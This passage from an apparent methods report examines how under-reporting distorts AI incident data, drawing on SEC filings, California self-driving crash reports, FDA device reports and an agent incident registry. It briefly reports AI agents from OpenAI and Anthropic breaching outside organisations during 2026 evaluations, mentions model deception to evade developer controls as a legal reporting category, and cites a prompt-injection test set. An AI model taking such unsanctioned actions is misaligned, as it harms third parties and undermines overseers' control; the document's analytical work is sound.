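How badly missing reports distort a partition depends on how many incidents go missing and from which groups. Nobody has measured either for AI incidents in general, because that would require a complete count of incidents to compare with the reports. Researchers have instead checked whether incidents in one record also appear in another. Two studies from 2026 compare public incident databases with the filings that US-listed companies make for investors. An older study compares two sets of reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

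### Incidents in securities filings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed US companies to file annual and quarterly reports, and another report when certain important events occur. Much of this disclosure depends on whether information is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations the researchers couldn't identify with confidence, or people and groups with no named firm. For each matched incident, they searched the company's filings over the next 12 months and recorded the most specific mention.

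| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor could therefore trace 7 of the 307 incidents, or 2.3% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.6%). Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the kind of harm in the incident.

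Most of the seven involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content could be traced, nor could any of the 57 errors by generative AI.

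General Motors had only 14 incidents in the sample but accounted for three of the seven that could be traced. None of Alphabet's 86 incidents or Microsoft's 35 could be traced. An analyst who used filings as the incident record would conclude that General Motors had more AI failures than Alphabet and Microsoft combined. Materiality sets a reporting threshold that rises with company size, since a loss that transforms Zillow's accounts would hardly show in Alphabet's.

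The study can't show whether severe incidents are more likely to appear in filings. Filings mentioned 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, but the study could reliably detect a difference only if the rate for severe incidents were about 13% or higher. The count of seven is also slightly uncertain because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the "legal consequence" group.

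Chincholikar and Chawla checked for missed disclosures by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the supposedly untraceable incidents, and found none. But only 20 of the 40 came from the 278 incidents with general warnings. Finding no misses in 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%, or about 39 of the 278. Even at that rate, about 85% of the sample would remain untraceable, so the main result holds, although the 2.3% figure may be too low.

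A missing incident doesn't mean a company broke the law or hid anything. The incident may have been immaterial, or the company may have discussed it in a press release or on its website, neither of which the study searched. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. Cybersecurity incidents, by contrast, have their own item on the SEC's form for important events.

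### Companies that disclose the risk but not the event

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied a more lenient test by checking whether a company's filings had named the kind of harm. They combined the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents. For 1,901 of these, a company registered with the SEC had filings both before and after the incident. A language model assigned each incident and each relevant passage in the filings to one of 24 risk types.

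They call an incident *covered* if the company had disclosed its risk type when the incident began and still did so in its next periodic filing, and *missed* if the company did neither. On this measure, 845 incidents (44.5%) were covered and 950 (50%) were missed. In another 99, the company disclosed the risk type only in the next filing, and in 7 it had dropped the disclosure by then. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That incident is covered because Alphabet had warned of harmful content in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms the same month cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which is missed because Alphabet did not disclose that kind of harm in any filing.

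Most covered incidents also went unreported. Starting in April 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta's January filing had warned of security risks from AI. Its next filing changed the wording but added nothing about the takeovers, yet the incident counts as covered. Overall, companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This is close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found, but the two samples overlap, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

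The share missed varied widely by type of harm and changed over time:

| Type of harm | Missed in earlier years | Missed in 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, including errors and attacks on the system | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Discriminatory or toxic content that demeans a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

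The pattern may arise because harms to society as a whole rarely give one person grounds to sue, so they cost the company little. Differences in how much each company discloses don't fully explain it. When the researchers shuffled risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, the expected share of the third group disclosed beforehand was 29%, compared with an actual share of 1%.

However, the share of incidents missed depends heavily on how finely the risks are divided. With seven broad categories instead of 24, it falls only from 50% to 42% overall, but from 98% to 58% for the third group. Under the broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosing damage to public information. Matching by risk type is already generous, though. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, 89 had a passage that described the harm, but nearly half of those passages were general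 remarks, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed".

The rise in disclosure over time is weak evidence about incidents. Companies began to disclose a risk type on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. More than 25% of the 972 came in the first quarter of 2024. Companies seem to have responded to the general attention to AI after ChatGPT's release, and an analyst who split the filings by year could mistake that response for a change in the AI systems.

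Both studies start from incidents that were already public, so they measure disclosure to investors, not total under-reporting. If the databases contained 10% of all incidents and filings mentioned 2.3% of those, an investor could trace about 0.2% of all incidents through filings. If the databases contained half, the figure would be about 1.2%. We can't tell from either study which assumption is closer to the truth.

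They also cover only companies registered with the SEC, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no such company. OpenAI, which was private, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Malicious use made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those that Allmendinger and colleagues could study, often because the records named no company.

### Disengagements missing from California's reports

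A *disengagement* occurs when a self-driving car leaves automated mode, usually so that a person can take over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies testing such cars to report each collision and to file a separate annual report on disengagements. A disengagement that ended in a crash could therefore appear in both a collision report and the annual report.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) examines 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. Of these, 41 involved a disengagement. Some of those 41 were missing from the annual reports, but the paper doesn't give the number.

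This is still more direct evidence of under-reporting than the filings provide, because the same company had to send both reports to the same agency. Some gaps may reflect different views of what counts as reportable. In 19 of the 41 cases, the test driver took over as a precaution, which a company might not have thought it had to report. The annual reports also had no uniform format until 2017.

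Even if we knew the missing share, we couldn't apply it to disengagements in general. Earlier studies that Song and colleagues cite found that fewer than 1% of disengagements led to a crash. If a company omits a disengagement that didn't lead to a crash, there is no collision report to reveal the omission, so such omissions could be more common.

### Why silence doesn't always reveal bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies should find it hard to hide bad results. Suppose AI developers have incident rates spread evenly between 0 and 10 per thousand runs. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost, and customers prefer low rates.

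If every developer stays silent, customers assume each one has the average rate of 5. Developers with rates below 5 therefore gain by publishing them. Customers then know that the silent developers have rates between 5 and 10, so they assume 7.5, and developers with rates below 7.5 publish too. This continues until only developers with the very worst rates have nothing to gain by publishing, so customers can infer that any developer who stays silent has one of those rates.

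Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the argument fails if a company may have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Suppose half the developers have never measured their incident rate. A silent developer may then be either ignorant or hiding a bad figure. Developers publish if their rate is below some level t, and t must equal the average rate of the silent group:

t = [0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (1 − t/10) × (10 + t)/2] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − t/10)].

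The first term in each part is for developers that never measured their rate, whose rates average 5, and the second is for those hiding a rate above t. The solution is t ≈ 5.9. About 41% of the developers that know their rate can therefore stay silent, since customers can't distinguish them from those that never measured.

Robert Verrecchia had shown in 1983 that a cost of disclosure has a similar effect, even if everyone knows that the company has the information. The cost might be a lawsuit or the loss of a trade secret. If it is as bad for a developer as seeming to have one more incident per thousand runs, a developer publishes only if its rate plus 1 is below what customers would otherwise assume. They assume the midpoint between t and 10, so

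t + 1 = (t + 10)/2, which gives t = 8.

Developers with rates above 8 stay silent, and customers correctly assume an average of 9 for them. Doubling the cost lowers this threshold, t, to 6. Silence still indicates a high rate, but customers no longer know how high any one silent company's rate is.

Incident reports fit Dye's case especially well because a company can prove that an incident happened but can hardly prove that none did. Suppose customers know that 20 of 100 companies had a serious incident, but not which ones. They assign each silent company a 20% chance of having had one. Any company that discloses an incident raises its own figure to 100%, so none do, and the other 80 have no way to show that they had none.

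The same ambiguity affects comparisons of companies' procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) includes OpenAI's account of its formal incident response plans, but for Google DeepMind it lists "No information found" under serious incident reporting frameworks. That entry doesn't show whether Google DeepMind had no framework or hadn't published one.

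American securities law also makes silence safer than a partial account, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to say nothing about a particular event. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But describing a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised can count as misleading. Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges of this kind, and Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million.

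These models assume that companies know what went wrong, but companies also choose how thoroughly to look for incidents. If customers compare published counts, a developer that reviews every log will appear worse than one that waits for complaints, even if both publish everything they find. In Dye's terms, a company that never measures its incident rate has a genuine excuse for not disclosing it.

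Strict reporting rules can have the same effect on a whole industry. Song and colleagues calculated 28 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars in testing, against about 4.4 for ordinary passenger cars. But the testers had to report minor collisions, and 88% of their crashes involved no injury, while the national figure includes only crashes that police recorded. The testers also drove mostly in a few busy cities. Some of the gap may be real, but the comparison makes self-driving cars look worse because their crash record is more complete.

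Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields in which recorded incident rates depended heavily on whether staff could report confidentially and without punishment. A rise in reports after a company introduces confidential, non-punitive reporting may therefore be a good sign.

### How agent incidents became public in 2026

Several AI agents attacked outside organisations in the spring and summer of 2026. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, the public learned of these attacks through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, but the brief concludes that these have important gaps.

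In the best-known case, the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. An analyst who relied on OpenAI's reports would have had no record of the attack for at least a week, even if OpenAI had published its findings immediately. If the target had been a small firm with no security team, the attack might never have become public.

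*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches itself on 30 July. The tests dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have stayed out of the public record for three months or more. In the British government's 122-run test, by contrast, the evaluator published the unsanctioned actions. With so few cases, a split by developer would depend largely on who was watching each company's agents.

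Delays of a few months are common in AI incident data. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date a database gave for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 5 to 485 days. With the same median, the previous section's exponential model gives a middle half of about 49 to 234 days, so it understates how many incidents take more than a year. Part of the delay comes from harms that continued for a long time before anyone recognised them.

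Many AI models remain in use for less than a year, so an analyst who assigns an incident to the model version that was current on its recorded date will often blame the wrong version. The date the harm began is a better choice, but it was available for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents.

Even a report filed promptly may leave out the conditions that an analyst needs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public databases usually lack sensitive details such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and information about the agent's tools, and make both available to investigators. Without these records, outsiders often can't tell whether an agent had more access than its task required.

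### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. As enacted, it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

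- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a mass-casualty attack
- deception by a model to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An agent can thus break into another company without triggering a report. GovAI notes that Californian officials considered the Hugging Face incident below the reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, so the event could appear in European records but not Californian ones.

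The EU's AI Act has separate duties for powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, sets deadlines for an initial report that range from 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, to 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, to 15 days for some other serious harms.

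The duties for high-risk systems will come later, with new starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). A low number of official European reports on hiring or credit systems before those dates would not be evidence of safety.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter, 72-hour reporting deadline, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI. The act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so a rise in reports from developers that month may reflect the new law rather than more incidents.

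Some important events fall outside these rules or fit them poorly. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all occurred during evaluations, so evaluation incidents are not a minor category. Rules that require confirmed harm can miss the theft of a model's weights, because the developer may know about the theft but not what the thief later does with them. Rules that consider each incident separately can also miss harm that builds up across many users when no single user's harm is enough to qualify.

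Much of what companies do report stays with the authorities. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides for annual summaries of anonymised, combined figures from 2027. These summaries could show whether reports are rising, but partitioning requires knowing the conditions of each incident. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, serious incident reports on high-risk systems go to market surveillance authorities, not the public. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

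The United States had no central federal database of AI incidents in December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described calls for one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change who receives incident reports. According to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law among the laws the bill would override, and incident reporting is one of the areas affected.

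Proposals to collect more reports try to change companies' incentives. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, with examples such as systematic model failures and errors that require widespread customer compensation or repair. This would leave companies less room to decide that an event didn't count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for others, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, which would lower the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model.

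A mandate can also produce more text without more information. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures were at first associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the association weakened. A rule for AI would be more useful to analysts if it required the date, system and deployment conditions of each incident, because general warnings lack the details needed to partition incidents.

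## What published analyses of AI failure data found

Researchers have searched crash reports, medical device reports and collections of agent incidents for the conditions under which AI systems fail most often or most seriously. They found strong patterns, but few knew how much each system had been used, and differences in reporting could have produced many of them.

### Severe crashes that came from the news

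Wang and Li (2019), in *Exploring the mechanism of crashes with automated vehicles using statistical modeling approaches*, fitted an early classification tree to AI failure data. Their data covered 113 crashes, 107 from the reports that California requires of companies testing automated vehicles and 6 from news coverage across the country. The tree predicted severity on a five-step scale from property damage to death. They grew it with rpart, using the Gini index, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a group are, to choose splits. The conditions included road type, collision type, who was at fault, and whether the car was driving itself.

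Wang and Li concluded that severe injuries were likely if the car was driving itself and was at fault, and that they were likely to happen on highways. The data contain only four crashes with a death or an incapacitating injury: Tesla crashes in Florida and California, an Uber test car crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a crash into a fire truck in Utah. Three of the four happened outside California, so they must have come from the six news cases. At least half of the news cases were therefore severe, compared with at most one of the 107 official reports.

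The two sources select crashes differently: journalists cover a crash outside California because someone died, while California also requires reports of minor bumps. Only five crashes in the data happened on highways, including the two fatal Tesla crashes. The highway split may therefore reflect where the report came from as much as how dangerous the road was. Refitting the tree to the official reports alone would test this, but would leave at most one fatal or incapacitating crash to explain.

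The tree classified 103 of the 113 crashes (91%) correctly, but Wang and Li tested it on the same crashes they had used to build it. Predicting "no injury" every time would have been correct for 97 of them. Four of the six additional correct classifications were the severe crashes just described. A separate regression estimated that, when the car was driving itself, the odds of a milder outcome were 57 times higher if it was not at fault. The 95% interval is wide, from about 8 to 400, as expected with so few severe cases. The fault data also need careful interpretation, because Wang and Li took them from the crash reports, which in California the company writes itself.

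The second tree predicted the type of collision and linked intersections with rear-end crashes. It was right for 79 crashes, while always guessing "rear end" would have been right for 69. Of the 113 crashes, 70 happened at intersections with traffic lights. Without the mileage or the number of intersections crossed, we can't tell whether intersections are especially risky or test cars just spend much of their time there.

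Zhang (2021) describes a study in which Wang and colleagues used a classification tree to look for the underlying causes of disengagements. Companies leave some disengagements out of their annual reports, so a tree fitted to those reports can make a cause look common just because companies report it more fully.

*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* also includes exposure. It covers 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes over about 3.67 million automated miles, or about one disengagement every 23 miles and one crash every 30,000. It found that the car, rather than the driver, was more likely to start a disengagement on ordinary streets than on high-speed roads, and became more likely to do so as systems matured. The second result could come from reporting. A company has to judge whether a driver's precautionary takeover counts, whereas a disengagement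 started by the car is easier to log. If experienced companies count fewer precautionary takeovers, the car's share of disengagements rises even if its driving hasn't changed.

### Crash patterns that follow the reporting rules

In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) studied the federal crash reports that NHTSA collects. After cleaning the data, they had 2,380 records from 2021 to July 2024. They divided the records into four clusters using k-means, which groups records with similar values, and then searched each cluster for association rules.

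One group consisted mostly of Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under specified conditions. Their crashes were typically at low speed on city streets, and airbags often did not deploy. Of these crashes, 47% were at intersections, and in 40% the car had stopped beforehand. Palit and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that Level 4 cars have limited ability to handle complex traffic. The other three groups consisted mostly of Level 2 cars, which need a supervising driver. The researchers describe most of these as Teslas travelling straight ahead on fast roads, and airbags deployed in most of the crashes in these groups.

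The reporting rules alone could produce much of this contrast. Companies then had to report every crash of an automated car, but a Level 2 crash only if it passed a threshold such as an airbag deployment. Suppose each kind of car had 100 crashes, airbags deployed in 20 of them, and the other 80 were minor bumps below the Level 2 threshold. The file would contain 100 Level 4 crashes, 20% of them with deployed airbags, and 20 Level 2 crashes, all with deployed airbags. A clustering method would find two types of crash, although both kinds of car had crashed in the same way.

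A rule from one of the Level 2 groups shows the effect of how companies learn about crashes. Among the group's records of crashes that companies learned of through telematics, meaning data that the car transmits, 96% were Tesla crashes without serious injury. Such crashes were 3.24 times as common among telematics records as in the whole group (the rule's lift). These figures imply that about 30% of the group's records were Tesla crashes without serious injury, and that telematics was the source for roughly four-fifths of those.

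We can't infer much from this rule about how safe Teslas are, because companies with connected cars hear about more of the mild crashes. In another rule from the same group, Level 2 crashes reported by Honda made up 90% of the crashes with moderate injuries but only about 35% of the group. Hondas might have worse crashes, or Honda might not hear about the mild ones. Comparing injuries only among crashes that both companies learned about in the same way would help to separate these explanations. Palit and colleagues also note that Tesla's reports often lack detailed information on injuries, so "no serious injury" may sometimes mean that Tesla didn't know.

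Missing information also shaped the groups. Palit and colleagues entered "Unknown" for blanks in categorical fields. Clustering treats "Unknown" like any other value, so it can group crashes because their records are incomplete. The researchers observe that the group with the Tesla and Honda rules has many unknowns, which they take as a sign of missing data or irregular reporting. They also removed duplicates by report number, which would leave two companies' reports on the same crash in the data, since each report has its own number.

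A high lift can also come from facts unrelated to risk. The search produced 9,165 rules, and the paper lists the ten with the highest lift in each group. The highest lift, 13.26, belongs to a rule that links the company Zoox with Toyota, because every Zoox record that met the rule's conditions involved a Toyota. Another rule, with a lift of 8.81, links rear damage on the automated car with front damage on the other vehicle and with the make Jaguar. Palit and colleagues conclude that automated Jaguars are prone to rear-end collisions. But a rule that links front damage on one vehicle with rear damage on the other, without mentioning a make, has a lift of 8.13. Most of the Jaguar rule's lift therefore comes from the fact that a rear-end collision damages the front of one vehicle and the rear of the other. The number of Jaguars in the data also depends on how far they drove, which the reports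 don't include.

### Medical devices with most of the reports

Medical device reports are even more concentrated. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports that the FDA received from 2010 to 2023. They counted reports by product code (the FDA's label for a type of device) and by whether the event was a malfunction, an injury or a death.

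| Product code | Reports | Cumulative share | Injury reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEX (identifies microbes) | 319 | 34% | 3 |
| NBW (blood glucose monitor) | 275 | 63% | 42 |
| PJA (analyses heart scans) | 101 | 74% | 7 |
| GKZ | 81 | 82% | 1 |
| MUJ | 48 | 87% | 5 |
| 15 other codes | 119 | 100% | 26 |

The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of events among AI devices, compared with about 85% among other devices. The first figure doesn't fit the paper's own table, where the two largest product codes hold 594 of the 943 reports (63%), the largest four hold 82%, and it takes 12 to pass 98%. Even if each code covered a single device, four devices could account for at most 82% of reports. The 98% figure may rest on a different count in the paper's supplement, but without that figure there is little reason to think that reports on AI devices are unusually concentrated.

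Reports are highly concentrated in two products, but Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these are the worst. They suggest that the manufacturers may be "particularly diligent about their reporting duties and/or quality control". They also note that nobody can compare the devices' safety without data on how often people use each one. Some failures may also be easier to notice. A laboratory can repeat a test that misidentifies a microbe, and a patient can check a strange glucose reading on another meter. By contrast, Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. Nobody would report it, because being unhelpful isn't a malfunction.

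A device with few reports can still have a serious fault. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Some reports, however, are not about device failures. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report indicated that the device was to blame. One user got a wrong reading after using expired test strips. A false negative from a heart scan turned out to be a human analyst's mistake.

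A tree that used severity as the outcome and split on product code would probably isolate a different product, code LNH. Of the 19 reports under that code, 16 were injury reports, compared with 3 of 319 for the microbe identification system. LNH might be a dangerous type of device, or its makers might rarely report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

The fields that could help to settle such questions are often empty:

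| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Event location | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Event date | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Event location is missing from all 943 reports, so no tree can use it to distinguish a hospital from a home. The 73% figure is uncertain, because the paper's counts for that field add up to 610 reports, or 65%. Consumers may explain part of the gap between AI devices and others. The maker of the glucose monitor wrote in one report that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting. If such reports have more blanks, a tree that treats "missing" as a value could separate home devices from hospital ones and make missing information look like a risk factor.

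*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used recalls as the outcome. The researchers followed 903 AI devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024, and 43 were recalled. They used a model to estimate how each characteristic changed the rate of recall over time. They searched the FDA's database for reports and looked for safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

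| Where the device had reports or notices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA reports only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A tree would split these devices by whether they had reports, because recall rates differ greatly between the two groups. But that difference overstates how well a report predicts a recall. European safety notices tell users about a manufacturer's corrective action, so a notice and an American recall may be two responses to the same fault. The study recorded whether a device had a report or notice by August 2024, so as the paper describes it, a report or notice issued after the recall could also count.

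Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 (51%) had no entry in either source, so an analyst who looked for problems only in the reports would have missed them. This is only an indirect measure of under-reporting, because some companies may have found a fault before it affected anyone, and the search by device name may have missed some reports.

Ren and colleagues also found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Products with hardware have more ways to fail, but people may also notice a broken part sooner than a wrong prediction. Missing information was again associated with the outcome, as 9 of the 18 devices with a problem coded as "insufficient information" were recalled.

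### Agent autonomy and the route to publication

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2026. They started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates. For each record, they noted whether a real person or organisation had suffered a consequence or someone had only shown that one could occur. Their main analysis uses 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted.

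Among those 336, the share with actual harm was 24%, and it rose steeply with the agent's autonomy:

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks and accidental failures: harm / records | 6 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 40 / 52 | 30 / 33 |
| Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations: harm / records | 1 / 76 | 0 / 23 | 0 / 117 | 2 / 26 |
| Share with harm, all records | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
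| Share with harm, same mix of records | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |

A tree given only the level of autonomy would split off fully autonomous agents, but records reach the registry by different routes. Attacks and accidents usually become public because they hurt someone, whereas security researchers mostly publish a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. Harm occurred in 78 of the 94 records of attacks and accidents (first row) and 3 of the 242 records from researchers (second row). Most records about assistants came from researchers, while most about fully autonomous agents came from attacks and accidents.

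If the tree could also split on the route to publication, it would split on that first, because doing so lowers the Gini index by 0.27, while separating fully autonomous agents from the rest lowers it by only 0.04. The last row of the table shows the results when each level of autonomy has the same mix of four routes (attacks, accidents, disclosures and demonstrations) as all 336 records. The range then narrows from 8–54% to 22–32%. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment with all 487 records and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The figures for agents that need approval depend on very few attacks and accidents, just two among the 336 records, so they are almost no evidence of whether approval works.

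This doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless. The route to publication depends partly on whether harm occurred, so adjusting for the route could also remove a real effect of autonomy. Even a perfect adjustment would give the share of published records with harm, not the rate of harm per run. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or rank vendors.

Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that "counts track who publishes" also applies to individual websites. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved actual harm. Removing that site raises the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could have affected which records they collected and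 how they coded them.

The registry lacks the data to test some of the conditions that matter most to a company. The agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487 records, and how the safety controls performed is unknown in 390. When a control works, there is seldom a public report, so a tree fitted to the remaining 97 records could easily make controls look useless.

Records like these are better suited to finding gaps in tests. That doesn't require a rate, because even a few confirmed failures of one kind are enough to justify a new test. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, which none of the InjecAgent cases test for.

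Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, sorted 150 incidents by the part of the system where the failure began. The systems combined several parts, such as document retrieval, a language model and outside tools. Document retrieval had the most incidents (38), and passing data between parts had the fewest (24). This ranking is weak evidence of where systems fail most, because if 150 independent incidents fell at random into five equally likely categories, differences at least this large would occur almost half the time.

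The selection of incidents could also have affected the order. To be included, an incident needed a documented cause and had to have affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. About half the incidents were silent, meaning the system kept running and passed its health checks but gave bad answers. These took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Silent failures that nobody noticed or explained are missing, so their true share is probably higher. The 97 incidents from open-source projects came largely from users of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and other designs may fail in other places.

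### Companies, contributors and newspapers

In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) grouped the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024 by deployer. Tesla had deployed the system in 39 incidents, Facebook in 36, Google in 28, Amazon in 21, OpenAI in 20 and the robotaxi company Cruise in 12. The deployer was unknown in 23.

These counts reflect use and press attention as well as failures. Tesla has more than three times as many incidents as Cruise, but it had sold millions of cars while Cruise ran a small fleet, so Cruise would rank higher per vehicle. The ranking also depends on the dataset. In Allmendinger and colleagues' newer collection, OpenAI ranked above every listed company except Alphabet. OpenAI's systems could have become more harmful in the meantime, but their use and press coverage had also grown.

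The incidents are more concentrated among a few submitters than among a few companies. Four named contributors supplied about half of the 657 incidents, and one of them, Daniel Atherton, supplied 149, almost four times Tesla's total. If a contributor follows self-driving cars closely, carmakers will have more recorded incidents. A simple check would be to add the contributor to the tree as a possible split. If a company stands out only in one person's submissions, that person's interests are a likely explanation.

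News coverage also affects which incidents are recorded. In the database, 143 articles came from *The Guardian*, 95 from *The Verge* and 94 from *The New York Times*. The AIAAIC Repository is similarly uneven by country, with 424 of its 905 entries linked to the United States and 21 to India. A tree that split on country would separate the United States early, but nobody could tell from these entries whether AI fails more often there.

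### Exposure and reporting corrections

None of these studies fits a tree to AI incident counts with both a measure of exposure and a correction for unreported incidents, and most have neither. The disengagement study has total mileage as a measure of exposure. Ren and colleagues account for how long each device had been authorised, but that treats a device used in one hospital the same as a device used in a thousand.

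Researchers in other fields have accounted for exposure and underreporting in separate models. Loh's tree for Swedish car insurance uses claims per unit of insured time, and Stoner and colleagues' model of tuberculosis in Brazil corrects for missed cases. California's self-driving car test reports are perhaps the best data for combining the two methods for AI. They include each company's mileage, and comparing crash reports with disengagement reports reveals some omissions. But an analyst could calculate rates only by company and period, because the mileage isn't broken down by conditions such as weather or time of day.

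## Estimating the reporting probability

Report counts measure only the incident rate multiplied by the reporting probability, so an analyst needs information from outside the reports to separate the two. The most dependable source is an audit, a search for both reported and unreported incidents. Other methods use a statistical model, repeated reports of the same incident, the overlap between two databases, or the runs that nobody reported. They cost less than an audit, but each relies on an assumption that often fails for AI incident data.

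### Auditing a random sample

In the two-developer example, developer B ran its agent 100,000 times and filed 17 reports. Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of B's logs and finds 40 incidents, of which B had reported 4. The estimated reporting probability π is 4/40 = 0.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.24. Dividing the 17 reports by these figures gives an estimate of about 170 incidents, with a 95% interval from about 72 to 610.

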